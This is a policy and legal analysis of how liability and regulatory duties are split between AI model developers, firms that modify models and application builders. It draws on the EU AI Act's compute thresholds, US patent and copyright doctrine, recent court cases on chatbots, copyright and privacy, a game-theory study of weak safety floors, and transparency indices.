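The amount of compute used to modify a model can be a poor guide to the modification's effect. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, cite research by Davidson and colleagues on techniques for improving a model after its main training. Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, which would be less than a thirtieth of the EU's threshold. Other researchers have found that further training that uses little compute can weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes unintentionally.

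*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) cites studies in which fine-tuning mostly strengthened abilities that a model already had and rarely altered its underlying capabilities. If that is generally true, the Commission has some reason to treat a lightly fine-tuned model as the same model. The argument is weaker for safeguards, because a model that can help with a dangerous task but refuses becomes riskier when it stops refusing, even if it has learned nothing new.

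Williams and colleagues acknowledge that there are surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from modified models. They suggest this may be because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm, and because journalists usually report how someone misused a product rather than whether anyone had altered its model.

In principle, the Commission could still act against a dangerous modification that used little compute, because the one-third figure is only an indicator of significant change. But in its FAQ, the Commission presents the figure more like a fixed rule, stating that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed it. A firm that read this and found its modification was 5,000 times below the threshold would have little reason to investigate further.

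### Changes that nobody has to report

If a modification is too small to make the modifier a provider, Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that the original provider must still keep the model's documentation accurate, unless the modifier releases the model under its own name. But the Act does not require the modifier to tell the original provider what it changed. Orrick recommends that developers use contracts to require reports, allow audits and recover the cost of any resulting fines.

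Contracts are less useful for open-weight models. A developer could lose its open-source exemption if its licence restricts modification too much, although the guidelines permit proportionate safety restrictions. It also can't easily enforce reporting terms against people who downloaded the model without its knowledge.

Some developers use their documentation to pass responsibility to others. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) collected over five million records from Hugging Face, including model descriptions, discussions and records of changes. Just over 1,500 of them, about 0.03%, explicitly mentioned the AI Act. The model descriptions that mentioned it mainly claimed compliance or assigned responsibility, for example to downstream users, and focused on who was responsible rather than how anyone would comply. A developer can comply without mentioning the Act, so the small number does not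 measure compliance. But a firm choosing a model on the site will probably seldom learn from the model's page who has taken on which duty.

The guidelines also do not specify whether a firm must add up repeated modifications. Orrick advises firms to keep a running total in case they must. Adding them up would be harder if the changes came from different companies. Suppose three firms modified the 70-billion-parameter model in turn, each using 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Together they would have used more than twice the amount that makes a modifier a provider, but each firm would be below that threshold.

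A similar gap exists at the threshold for systemic risk. The Commission's consultation draft would have made a modifier a provider if its compute, added to the original developer's, took a model from below 10²⁵ FLOP to above it. Hacker and Holweg welcomed this because it would have stopped companies from avoiding the heavier duties by dividing the work. The final guidelines omit this rule from their section on modifiers. A firm could therefore take a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and add 2 × 10²⁴, reaching 1.1 × 10²⁵ while using less than a third of the original compute. If one company did all the training, the ordinary rules would count both amounts. The gap exists only if the original model used between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission could still argue that the change was significant.

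### Judging a modification by its effects

A more direct method would be to run the same tests on the model before and after the modification. Hacker and Holweg describe such a rule, under which any fine-tuning could count as substantial unless thorough testing showed that the model's risks were materially unchanged. The rule would cover cheap changes with serious effects and exempt expensive ones that made no difference to risk. Keeping a copy of the original model would also help to trace faults. If repeated tests produced a harmful answer from the modified version but not from the original, the modification would be the likely cause.

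The main drawback is the amount of testing required. Suppose the original model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and the modified one refuses 97%. With 100 test requests, a firm would expect one failure from the original and three from the modified model, a difference that could easily be chance. To be confident that the difference is real, the firm might need 2,000 requests, which would produce about 20 failures from the original and 60 from the modified model. It would have to repeat the test for each kind of risk. Regulators would also have to decide which differences matter, since modifications are meant to change how a model behaves. Hacker and Holweg think many downstream firms lack the expertise or resources to do such testing systematically.

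They start instead by classifying types of modification. New prompts, settings and retrieval databases are usually insubstantial. Extensive fine-tuning is substantial, and training on people's ratings of the model's answers generally is too. Distillation normally produces a new model. But the type of modification isn't enough to decide the matter, because the same technique can be harmless with one set of data and dangerous with another. So they keep the one-third compute threshold and add "consequence scanning", a structured review of what could go wrong. A firm would become a provider if it crossed the compute threshold or if the review found a major new risk.

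Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would normally pass the review. Fine-tuning on news reports might not, because the model could learn to associate real people with crimes they did not commit. A database of ordinary company documents would raise little concern, but one drawn from a nuclear oversight agency might raise more. The firm would take on the basic duties in Articles 53 and 54 if the review found general risks, and also those in Article 55 if it found systemic risks.

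This approach costs much less than full testing, but it relies on the judgement of a firm that would prefer to stay outside the rules. Firms would also lose the certainty of a numerical threshold, since every modification would need a review. And the duties may not fit the problem. Under Sun and colleagues' test, a firm that connects a database has changed only the system, not the model. Hacker and Holweg partly accept this. If an AI maintenance assistant consults an outdated manual and a worker is injured, they would rely on liability law and any high-risk rules, because testing the model would not reveal the error in the manual.

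### Restricting modifiers, developers or neither

Williams and colleagues compare three policies for firms that modify models, which governments could combine. One is to regulate the modifiers directly, so that an authority could order a firm to correct a dangerous modification without going through the original developer. But the authority would have to supervise a great many firms. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, had over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 and over 18,000 by the end of that year. Compliance costs would burden start-ups most, and some might leave the market or ignore the rules. Many modifiers also have too little access to the original model to find or fix the risks they create.

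Governments could instead require developers to limit what others do to their models. Developers might check customers' identities, block certain kinds of training, monitor use, or allow a safety margin in their own tests for later improvements. Several already do some of this, and regulators would have far fewer companies to supervise. However, a developer might protect itself by banning useful modifications or storing customers' conversations for long periods. Regulators would have no direct power over a modifier that got around the restrictions. A developer could also set up a subsidiary to do training that the law forbade only to the parent company. Many of these measures are impractical for open-weight models.

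Instead of creating new regulatory duties, governments could publish guidance on good practice and clarify when a firm that modifies a model must pay for harm. Voluntary guidance is quick to introduce, but firms can ignore it, and small ones may lack the means to follow it. Liability applies only after someone has been hurt, and a victim may struggle to prove which company's work caused the injury.

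Hacker and Holweg explain that under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes liable as a manufacturer. Member states must write the directive into national law by December 2026. It covers only death, personal injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data, so a job applicant whom a modified model treated unfairly would have to rely on discrimination law or other national rules.

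Williams and colleagues would begin with guidance and require developers to consider likely modifications in their risk assessments. If harm continued, they would add duties for modifiers. Those duties would apply only to firms that modified an already regulated model and either knowingly altered its safeguards significantly or had other reason to believe the change could create an unacceptable risk. That other reason could be a developer's warning, a large gain in a dangerous ability or heavy use of compute. These firms would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable or that they had taken effective measures to reduce it.

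This test would cover removal of safeguards that takes little compute, which the EU's one-third compute threshold misses. It would also exempt most firms, including one that trained a model on a million CVs without changing its safeguards. But it depends on what the modifier knew or should have suspected, which is harder to prove than a compute total. A firm that weakened safeguards by accident might also fall outside the test. People who remove safeguards to cause harm are unlikely to register, so the authority would have to find their models by other means.

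## How have courts divided responsibility between toolmaker and user?

Williams and colleagues propose a test for modifiers that depends on what a firm knew or had reason to suspect. Patent judges have long applied such tests, because a company can help its customers infringe a patent without infringing it itself. These rules are separate from patent eligibility because they apply once a patent exists, and they determine who must pay when one party supplies a tool and another uses it.

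### Parts, manuals and deliberate ignorance

Under Section 271 of the US patent statute, anyone who makes, uses or sells a patented invention without permission is liable for direct infringement, even if they have never heard of the patent. Section 271(b) extends liability to anyone who "actively induces" another person's infringement. Section 271(c) extends it to anyone who knowingly sells an important component specially suited to infringement, but does not cover sellers of a "staple article", meaning a general-purpose good with substantial lawful uses.

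If someone patented a way of controlling an insulin pump with a neural network, a company that sold ordinary processors to pump makers would not be liable under section 271(c), because processors have many lawful uses. A company could be liable under that section if it sold a network trained only for the patented method. The processor company could still be liable for inducement if its manual taught pump makers to carry out the method, and the processor's lawful uses would not be a defence.

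In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong company had copied a French rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for conflicting patents without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court held that a company induces infringement only if it knows that the other party's acts infringe a patent. The court treated deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but carelessness would not have been enough. British law is stricter with suppliers of components, who can be liable if the infringing use would have been obvious to a reasonable person.

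*Ricoh v. Quanta* (2008) concerned optical disc drives that allegedly contained components for a patented recording method. The Federal Circuit held that the drive's other uses did not protect the seller if a separable component had no use except infringement. By analogy, a regulator could judge a recruitment feature in a general assistant separately from the assistant's ability to write recipes. This approach may be more useful than the broader rule protecting products with substantial lawful uses, because almost every general-purpose model has such uses.

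### When nobody performs every step

Patented methods raise another problem, because companies can divide the steps between them. Akamai held the rights to a method of delivering web content from many servers. One step was to tag the parts of a page, such as images, that those servers would store. Its competitor Limelight carried out the other steps but left the tagging to its customers. A jury awarded Akamai more than $40 million.

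In *Limelight v. Akamai* (2014), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that Limelight could not have induced an infringement that nobody had committed. The justices acknowledged that companies might evade patents by dividing the steps between them, but left the Federal Circuit to reconsider when one party is responsible for steps another performs. In 2015, the Federal Circuit decided that a party is responsible if it directs or controls the other's performance, or if the two form a joint enterprise. Control includes making a benefit conditional on a step and setting how or when the other party performs it. The court restored the verdict against Limelight because its standard contract required customers to do the tagging if they wanted the service, and its engineers helped them.

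*Eli Lilly v. Teva* (2017) applied this test to generic drugmakers, doctors and patients. The patent covered giving a cancer drug to patients who had first taken vitamins, including folic acid. Patients took the folic acid at home, but the Federal Circuit attributed that step to the doctors because they would withhold the drug from patients who skipped it. It then held that the makers of a generic version would induce infringement because their labels told doctors to instruct patients to take folic acid.

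Legislators writing AI rules could borrow the control test to deal with firms that divide regulated work. Under the EU guidelines, several firms can each modify a model without any of them using enough compute to become its provider. A regulator could add their work together if one company had planned the work or made payment conditional on it. The test would not help where unconnected firms modified the same open-weight model.

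### From video recorders to internet access

The US Copyright Act has no equivalent of section 271(c), so the Supreme Court borrowed the rule from patent law. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued Sony because people used its Betamax recorders to copy television programmes. The Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four, holding that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if it is capable of substantial lawful uses. Most owners recorded programmes to watch later, which the majority considered fair use. Sony also had no contact with buyers after the sale.

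The Court also borrowed inducement, in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). Two companies distributed file-sharing software that had lawful uses, but people mostly used it to copy music and films. The justices found strong evidence that the companies intended this use. The companies had sought out former users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service notorious for infringement, had not tried to build filters, and earned more advertising revenue as use grew. The lack of filters alone would not have made them liable.

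The Supreme Court heard *Cox v. Sony*, a case about an internet provider, in December 2025 and decided it on 25 March 2026. Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026) explains that Sony and other music companies relied on more than 163,000 infringement notices. They argued that Cox kept repeat infringers online to preserve its subscription revenue, while cutting off customers who didn't pay. A jury awarded them $1 billion. An appeals court ordered the damages recalculated but left Cox liable for contributing to the infringement.

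The Supreme Court reversed that finding too. Under the standard quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, a provider is liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A copyright owner can show this intent by proving that the provider induced infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Knowing that some subscribers infringe is not enough. According to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but would have kept a broader test, under which a material contribution can also make a company liable.

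Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability* suggests that the *Cox* decision may affect generative AI services. A developer that received complaints about customers using its model to copy novels could argue that, like Cox, it merely offered a general service. But Cox carried files that its subscribers chose, while a model produces the text itself. A novelist might therefore accuse the developer itself of copying, and *Cox* would not be a defense to that claim. A copyright ruling also does not stop legislators from requiring developers to act on misuse they know about.

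### Prompts that draw out the content

China's first criminal case over AI pornography depended on what an app's developers had added to someone else's model. Yicai Global's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* reports that two developers created the companion chatbot AlienChat in May 2023 and illegally connected it to language models from abroad without a security assessment or registration. They wrote system prompts that bypassed the models' restrictions on obscene content, then used popularity rankings and rewards to attract more users. HaystackID's *When AI Becomes Accomplice* reports that the app had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of whom had paid a total of 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000).

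In September 2025, a Shanghai court sentenced two developers of an AI chatbot app to prison, one for four years and the other for eighteen months. Their offence was "creating pornographic material for profit", according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). Sun and colleagues read the ruling as faulting the system's developer, not the underlying model, because the system's components had drawn out the content. The ruling is good evidence that an app's developers can be responsible for what they get a model to produce, but weaker evidence that the model's supplier is not responsible, since both defendants had worked on the app.

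The appeal court adjourned the case in January 2026 to wait for expert opinions on the technology, and it appears not to have ruled since. An expert could compare the model's replies with and without the developers' prompts. If the model wrote obscene replies without them, the prompts would explain less of the result, though the developers would still have chosen the model, promoted the content and taken the money.

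Chinese copyright cases have also depended on the conduct of the company that runs the service. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) describes a November 2025 ruling in which another Shanghai court held a user liable for infringement but cleared the AI platform. The platform had a complaints procedure and copyright terms in its user agreement, and there was no evidence that it was at fault. CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co., Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology* describes a contrasting case from Hangzhou, in which a platform let users upload pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, to train a model and generate new images. The appeal court held the platform liable for contributing to the infringement. The Shanghai ruling sets a fairly low standard if a complaints procedure and copyright terms are usually enough, because neither stops a model from producing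 infringing pictures.

### A supplier inside another company's product

An American case tested whether the company behind a chatbot app's underlying technology could be liable for the app. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters in Character Technologies' app. According to the complaint, the founders had developed the model behind it as engineers at Google, which declined to release their earlier chatbot on safety and fairness grounds. Google later supplied their new company with cloud computing, then agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license its model and rehired the founders.

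In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component of Character Technologies' app. Under Florida law, a component's maker is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in building the component into the product and this made the product defective and caused the harm. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app's design and supplied computing that the app could not have existed without. The court was ruling on whether the case could proceed, so it had to assume that these allegations were true.

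She also set limits, reasoning that Google had not supplied a component if the app merely used technology similar to what Google had already made public. She distinguished an earlier case in which a company had designed car seats with the carmaker. That did not count as substantial participation because most components are meant to work inside a larger product. The AI company behind the CV-screening tool looks more like the seat maker, provided it sells the same API to everyone. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* describes the history between Google and the app company as complex, and few model suppliers have such close ties to a customer.

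Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting the app company's wrongdoing. That claim requires actual knowledge and substantial assistance, so overlooking warning signs or providing routine services is not enough. The judge found the allegations sufficient because Google's researchers had studied the dangers of such models and Google had adapted its services to the app company's needs. She contrasted Google's role with Twitter's in a 2023 case, in which the US Supreme Court refused to hold Twitter liable for helping terrorists who used the platform like everyone else.

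The main complaint was still about the app. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* (2025), the judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of alleged defects in the app's design. Google told Law360 that it had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). No court decided who was right, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

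If other courts adopt this reasoning, model developers will face less legal risk when they stay out of the design of customers' products. A developer that helped the CV-screening firm tune the model for warehouse jobs might prevent unfair rankings, but its help could later count as substantial participation. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires suppliers to give information and assistance to firms that build on their models. Legislators who want that cooperation could protect suppliers from liability when they help in good faith to make a product safer.

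### Is the model itself an unlawful copy?

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled within a week of each other and disagreed about whether a model can contain copies of the works it was trained on. If the weights are an unlawful copy, anyone who stores or distributes them could infringe, including a software firm that downloads the model for a harmless purpose. If they are not, liability depends more on who produced the infringing output.

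In the Munich case, GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports GEMA's argument that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple questions. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court found copying both inside the model and in its output. An EU exception for text and data mining covered the preparation of training data but not the memorisation of lyrics in the model. According to Hogan Lovells, it made no difference that the model stored the lyrics as probability values rather than ordinary text.

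Particle.news' *Munich Court Rules ChatGPT Violated Copyright Over German Song Lyrics* reports that the judges rejected OpenAI's argument that users alone were responsible for what the chatbot wrote. That conclusion is easy to accept when a simple question produces a whole verse, but it would be harder to accept if the user had pasted in half the song and pressed the chatbot to continue.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the judges recognised that removing material from a trained model is difficult but left OpenAI to find a way. The article suggests output filters, licences or retraining. A filter would keep the lyrics from users but leave the copy in the model, and the court had found that copy unlawful in itself. OpenAI said it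 would appeal, so the judgment was not final.

In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Getty still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. The judge disagreed and found, in a passage that IRIS Merlin reproduces, that the model's weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are purely the product of patterns learned in training.

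Getty won a small part of its case under trade mark law because early versions of Stability's model sometimes added Getty's watermark to the pictures they generated. The judge held Stability responsible for those watermarks, rather than the users who typed the prompts, because Stability controlled the training images.

The two rulings are partly compatible, since the Munich judges had seen the model output lyrics, while the London judge found no stored pictures on the evidence before her. But the same Munich court went further in 2026, in a case against Suno, a music generator. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards detail but still contains a recognisable work. The court held that offering the model to the public was a separate infringement.

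Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025 and argues that something can be an "infringing copy" even if it never contained an actual copy. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, 2026). A win might achieve less than Getty hopes. Only the downloadable version brings the weights into the UK, while the web version runs on servers abroad (Taylor Wessing, 2026). Developers could therefore avoid the ruling by hosting their models abroad, and the burden would fall mainly on those who publish weights.

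An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested focusing on the chatbot. Like Company, a Hungarian web publisher, accuses Google of reproducing its articles through Gemini, which can retrieve news from the web as it answers. In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained its models on these articles. He added that the data mining exception generally permits training, but warned that some of his views on such hypothetical matters are provisional (Szpunar, 2026, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*).

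In the Advocate General's view, a chatbot's answer may infringe the publisher's rights if it reuses an article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release on the opinion, adds that the provider is responsible if the infringing use is inherent in its business model or if the provider has not taken credible and effective measures against that use. This is much stricter than *Cox*, where an internet provider could know about infringement, do little about it and still not be liable. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule. If they follow it, Google could comply by changing what Gemini retrieves and quotes, without altering the underlying model.

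### Remedies that leave the weights alone

Privacy authorities have also acted mainly against services. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, partly because it saw no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train the model. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and restored it about a month later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training. Sun and colleagues point out that these measures applied to the ChatGPT service, although the model behind it may already have absorbed the data. The authority also fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, but a fine does not remove data from a model. OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

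Clearview AI built a face-search service from billions of photographs copied from the web. The American Civil Liberties Union sued under an Illinois law on biometric data. In a May 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop giving most private companies in the United States access to its database of faceprints, the numerical descriptions it uses to match faces. Clearview kept its trained algorithm, and its chief executive said it would sell the algorithm to businesses without the database.

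According to Sun and colleagues, Clearview had argued that the algorithm was a neutral model, separate from the data. Their definition also treats the trained algorithm as the model and the database as another part of the system. But separating the two afterwards doesn't show that Clearview trained the algorithm lawfully. The settlement left that question open because it was an agreement between the two sides, not a court ruling. Clearview stopped operating in the EU, Canada and Australia but not in most of the US, which Sun and colleagues attribute mainly to differences in privacy law.

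Regulators can act against the model itself. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission accused the photo app Everalbum of misleading users about facial recognition and about deleting their pictures. The settlement required it to delete those pictures and the models and algorithms it had developed with them. Everalbum was a small company, and its models had a narrow purpose. Deleting a general-purpose model would disrupt thousands of products whose makers had done nothing wrong, so a regulator would need a stronger reason to demand it.

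### How much knowledge and control is enough?

Most of these AI cases ended in settlements or in rulings that a higher court may reverse, so they are better evidence of which facts judges consider important than of where the law will end up. The US Supreme Court's patent and copyright decisions are firmer, but they are about other technologies. The table compares what each rule requires before a supplier becomes liable.

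| Rule | What the supplier must know or intend | What the supplier must have done |
|---|---|---|
| US patents, inducement | Know that the other party's acts infringe | Encouraged or instructed them |
| US patents, components | Know that the part is specially suited to infringement | Sold an important part with no substantial lawful use |
| US copyright after *Cox* | Intend that customers use the service to infringe | Induced infringement or tailored the service to it |
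| Florida, aiding and abetting | Actually know of the wrongdoing | Given substantial assistance |
| Florida, component makers | Knowledge not required under strict liability | Supplied a defective part, or helped substantially to build it into a product that became defective |
| EU, the Advocate General's proposal | No separate requirement in the press release | Relied on infringing use in its business model, or failed to take credible and effective measures against it |

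Rules that make liability depend on knowledge can discourage companies from looking for problems. Google's research into the dangers of its models became part of the case against it in *Garcia*, and a company that had done no research would have given the plaintiff less to use. *Global-Tech* covers a company that deliberately avoids learning the truth, but not one that simply never looks. A statutory duty to test, like the one in the AI Act for models with systemic risk, reduces the incentive not to look.

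A supplier's control over its product affects what it can know and prevent. Sony could do nothing about a recorder once it was in someone's home, and a developer that has published its model's weights is in much the same position. A developer that hosts its model has far more control. An internet provider can likewise suspend its subscribers' accounts, but *Cox* shows that American copyright law doesn't always require a supplier to use such power.

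Design and stated purpose are often easier to prove than knowledge because companies put them in writing. The AlienChat developers' system prompts, Grokster's appeals to Napster users and the drug labels in *Eli Lilly* all showed what a company wanted its customers or its product to do. But good wording can't protect a company whose product is designed to do the opposite. If the CV-screening firm promised fair treatment in its brochure but told the model to prefer candidates without career gaps, a court would probably give the instruction more weight.

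The case closest to the CV-screening example is *Mobley v. Workday*, in California. A man who had applied unsuccessfully for more than a hundred jobs alleged that Workday's screening software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that the employers made the decisions. In July 2024, a federal judge let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated their traditional task of rejecting candidates to its software. She distinguished this from software that merely applies an employer's own criteria. The ruling did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. By the judge's reasoning, the CV-screening firm could be liable alongside the employer if its tool rejected candidates, but the model's developer would be harder to hold liable unless it had helped design the screening.

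## What happens when rules reach only one layer, or follow the firm instead?

If other courts follow the reasoning in *Mobley v. Workday*, they may hold the CV-screening firm responsible for unfair rankings, and mostly not the model's developer. Most governments outside the United States and China have also attached their rules mainly to applications. A developer that knows its customers are legally responsible might then spend less on safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, used game theory, the mathematics of how parties respond to each other's choices, to find out when this would make the finished product less safe.

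### A safety floor for one firm or both

Their model has a general developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's technology for one market. A regulator first sets a safety minimum, or floor, for one or both firms. The firms then agree how to split the revenue. Next, the developer decides how safe to make the general technology, and then the specialist decides how much safety to add. If either firm refuses to take part, neither earns anything. In the full version the firms also choose how well the technology performs, but the main result appears even when they choose only safety.

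Safety is a number that starts at zero. Let *b* be the level the developer reaches and *s* the level of the finished product. In the simplest case, the product earns revenue equal to *s*, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each improvement costs more than the last. If the firms split the revenue equally:

developer's profit = *s*/2 − *b*²

specialist's profit = *s*/2 − (*s* − *b*)²

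Without a floor, each firm adds safety until a little more would cost as much as its half of the extra revenue. Each firm stops at 0.25, so the product's total safety is 0.5.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.4, which is lower than the firms were already delivering. The developer can then leave all the safety work to the specialist, which must reach 0.4 in order to sell. The developer's revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.2, but its profit rises because it saves its entire cost of about 0.063. The specialist makes a profit of 0.04, which is still better than leaving the market. The product is less safe than it would have been with no rule. Without the rule, the developer couldn't have done this profitably, because the specialist would have added only its usual 0.25 and revenue would have halved.

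The first and last rows of the table are examples from the paper, and the others apply its formulas with the same equal split.

| Rule | Developer's level | Finished product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Floor of 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Floor of 0.6 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
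| Floor of 0.5 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With an equal split, a floor that applies only to the specialist reduces safety only if it lies between 0.375 and 0.5. A lower floor changes nothing, and a higher one makes the product safer but lets the developer take most or all of the profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that every fixed split that gives both firms a share has a range of floors that reduce safety.

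Floors for both firms can make the product safer and both firms richer. The firms would not reach this outcome on their own. If the developer voluntarily went to 0.5, the specialist would still add only 0.25, and the developer would make less money than if it did less. A rule that binds both firms lets each invest knowing that the other must too.

### How far the result carries over

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares a rule for applications alone to one that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duties on their suppliers. He adds that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. "Weak" here means only a floor at or below the level the firms would have reached anyway, so the result is not an argument against strict rules for applications.

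The size of the effect depends heavily on how the firms share revenue, which in the model they settle after the regulator announces the floor. In the paper's own example of backfiring, the floor is 0.49 and the firms choose the split that maximises their joint profit. The developer takes about 88% of the revenue and hardly reduces its effort, so safety falls only from 0.5 to 0.49. By the same formulas, a floor of 0.4 would do no harm with this bargaining, because the firms would earn more together by giving the developer slightly less than 40%, which would remove its reason to reduce its effort. A small firm that pays a standard price for API access can't bargain over the split, so the fixed split may be closer to its situation.

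The result also depends on customers paying more for safer products. If employers can't tell a fair CV tool from an unfair one, neither firm has a commercial reason to invest in fairness, so there is no voluntary effort for a weak floor to displace. The analysis also assumes that the specialist can make up for anything the developer leaves out, but in practice the CV-screening firm can't repair a model it can't inspect. If that forced the firm out of the market, the developer would lose revenue too. This would give the developer a reason to keep investing, but only if the regulator notices that the product fails the test.

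Developers also usually serve many markets. In one of the paper's examples, a developer supplies three specialists. A floor for all three lowers safety in two of their markets. A rule for hiring tools alone would give a developer with thousands of other customers much less reason to change the model.

Regulators seldom know how safe a product would be without a rule, so they can't easily tell whether a proposed floor is weak in this sense. Setting a floor for the developer as well would protect against that mistake. Article 53 of the AI Act provides only part of this protection, because it requires developers to supply information but doesn't set a level of safety.

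### What developers disclose

A specialist also needs to know what the developer has already done before deciding what to add. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators covering the data and computing behind a model, the model itself, and its use after release. The researchers asked the companies to report on their own practices and gathered the information themselves for six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

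The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added new companies, so the fall partly reflects a different test. But some companies did stop publishing information, including AI21 Labs, which disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. A firm that trains another company's model further needs that figure to work out whether it has passed the EU's one-third threshold.

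Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models and what effect that use has. Publishing a model's weights didn't guarantee openness about anything else. Among companies that release weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. If the test questions were in a model's training data, a high score is poor evidence of how it will handle new CVs.

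The index measures public disclosure, but a developer can meet its documentation duty under Article 53 by giving the documentation to its customers privately. The CV-screening firm might therefore know more than the scores suggest. The scores also date from before August 2026, when the EU could first enforce that duty.

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined products further downstream. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used AI agents, using public documents and correspondence with the companies. They did not test the agents, and only four companies gave substantive comments on the draft entries.

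Eight of the 45 items concerned safety and evaluation, or 240 entries across the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of them. The gaps were largest among agents for businesses, at 66% of entries, and smallest among chat products, at 44%. Twenty-five of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests. Only four had a document evaluating the agent itself and not just the model inside it. A company with a blank entry may still have run tests, but customers can't rely on results they have never seen.

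HubSpot's Breeze lets businesses build agents by filling in templates. HubSpot reported that an outside firm had tested the product's security, but published neither the method nor the results. A deployer, such as an employer using a builder like this to sort job applications, would have little evidence to check.

Nearly all the agents developed outside the leading laboratories and China relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Evaluators could therefore cover much of the market by examining a few models.

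### Should the provider hand over the model?

*To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (Engler, 2022) proposed a more drastic remedy while EU legislators were still negotiating the AI Act. A developer selling a model for a high-risk use such as hiring, medicine or education would have to give the downstream firm the trained model itself and documentation on the data and training. The firm could then attack the model with other AI systems, measure its errors in new ways, or remove parts of it. API access allows much less of this, and usage-based charges discourage large tests.

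The argument builds on legal scholar Guido Calabresi's idea of the "cheapest cost avoider". In *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, Engler and Renda (2022) use the term for the party that can most effectively recognise and reduce a risk. For AI, the knowledge needed to do this may be split between the developer and the deployer, and moving the model would bring that knowledge together.

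Engler sees two further advantages. Legislators would not have to define general-purpose AI, because the rule would apply to any pre-trained model in a high-risk use. Regulators could also hold the downstream firm to all the requirements, since it would have everything it needed to meet them. Laufer and colleagues' result casts doubt on the second advantage, because in their model a single weak duty at the end of the chain allows the developer to cut back.

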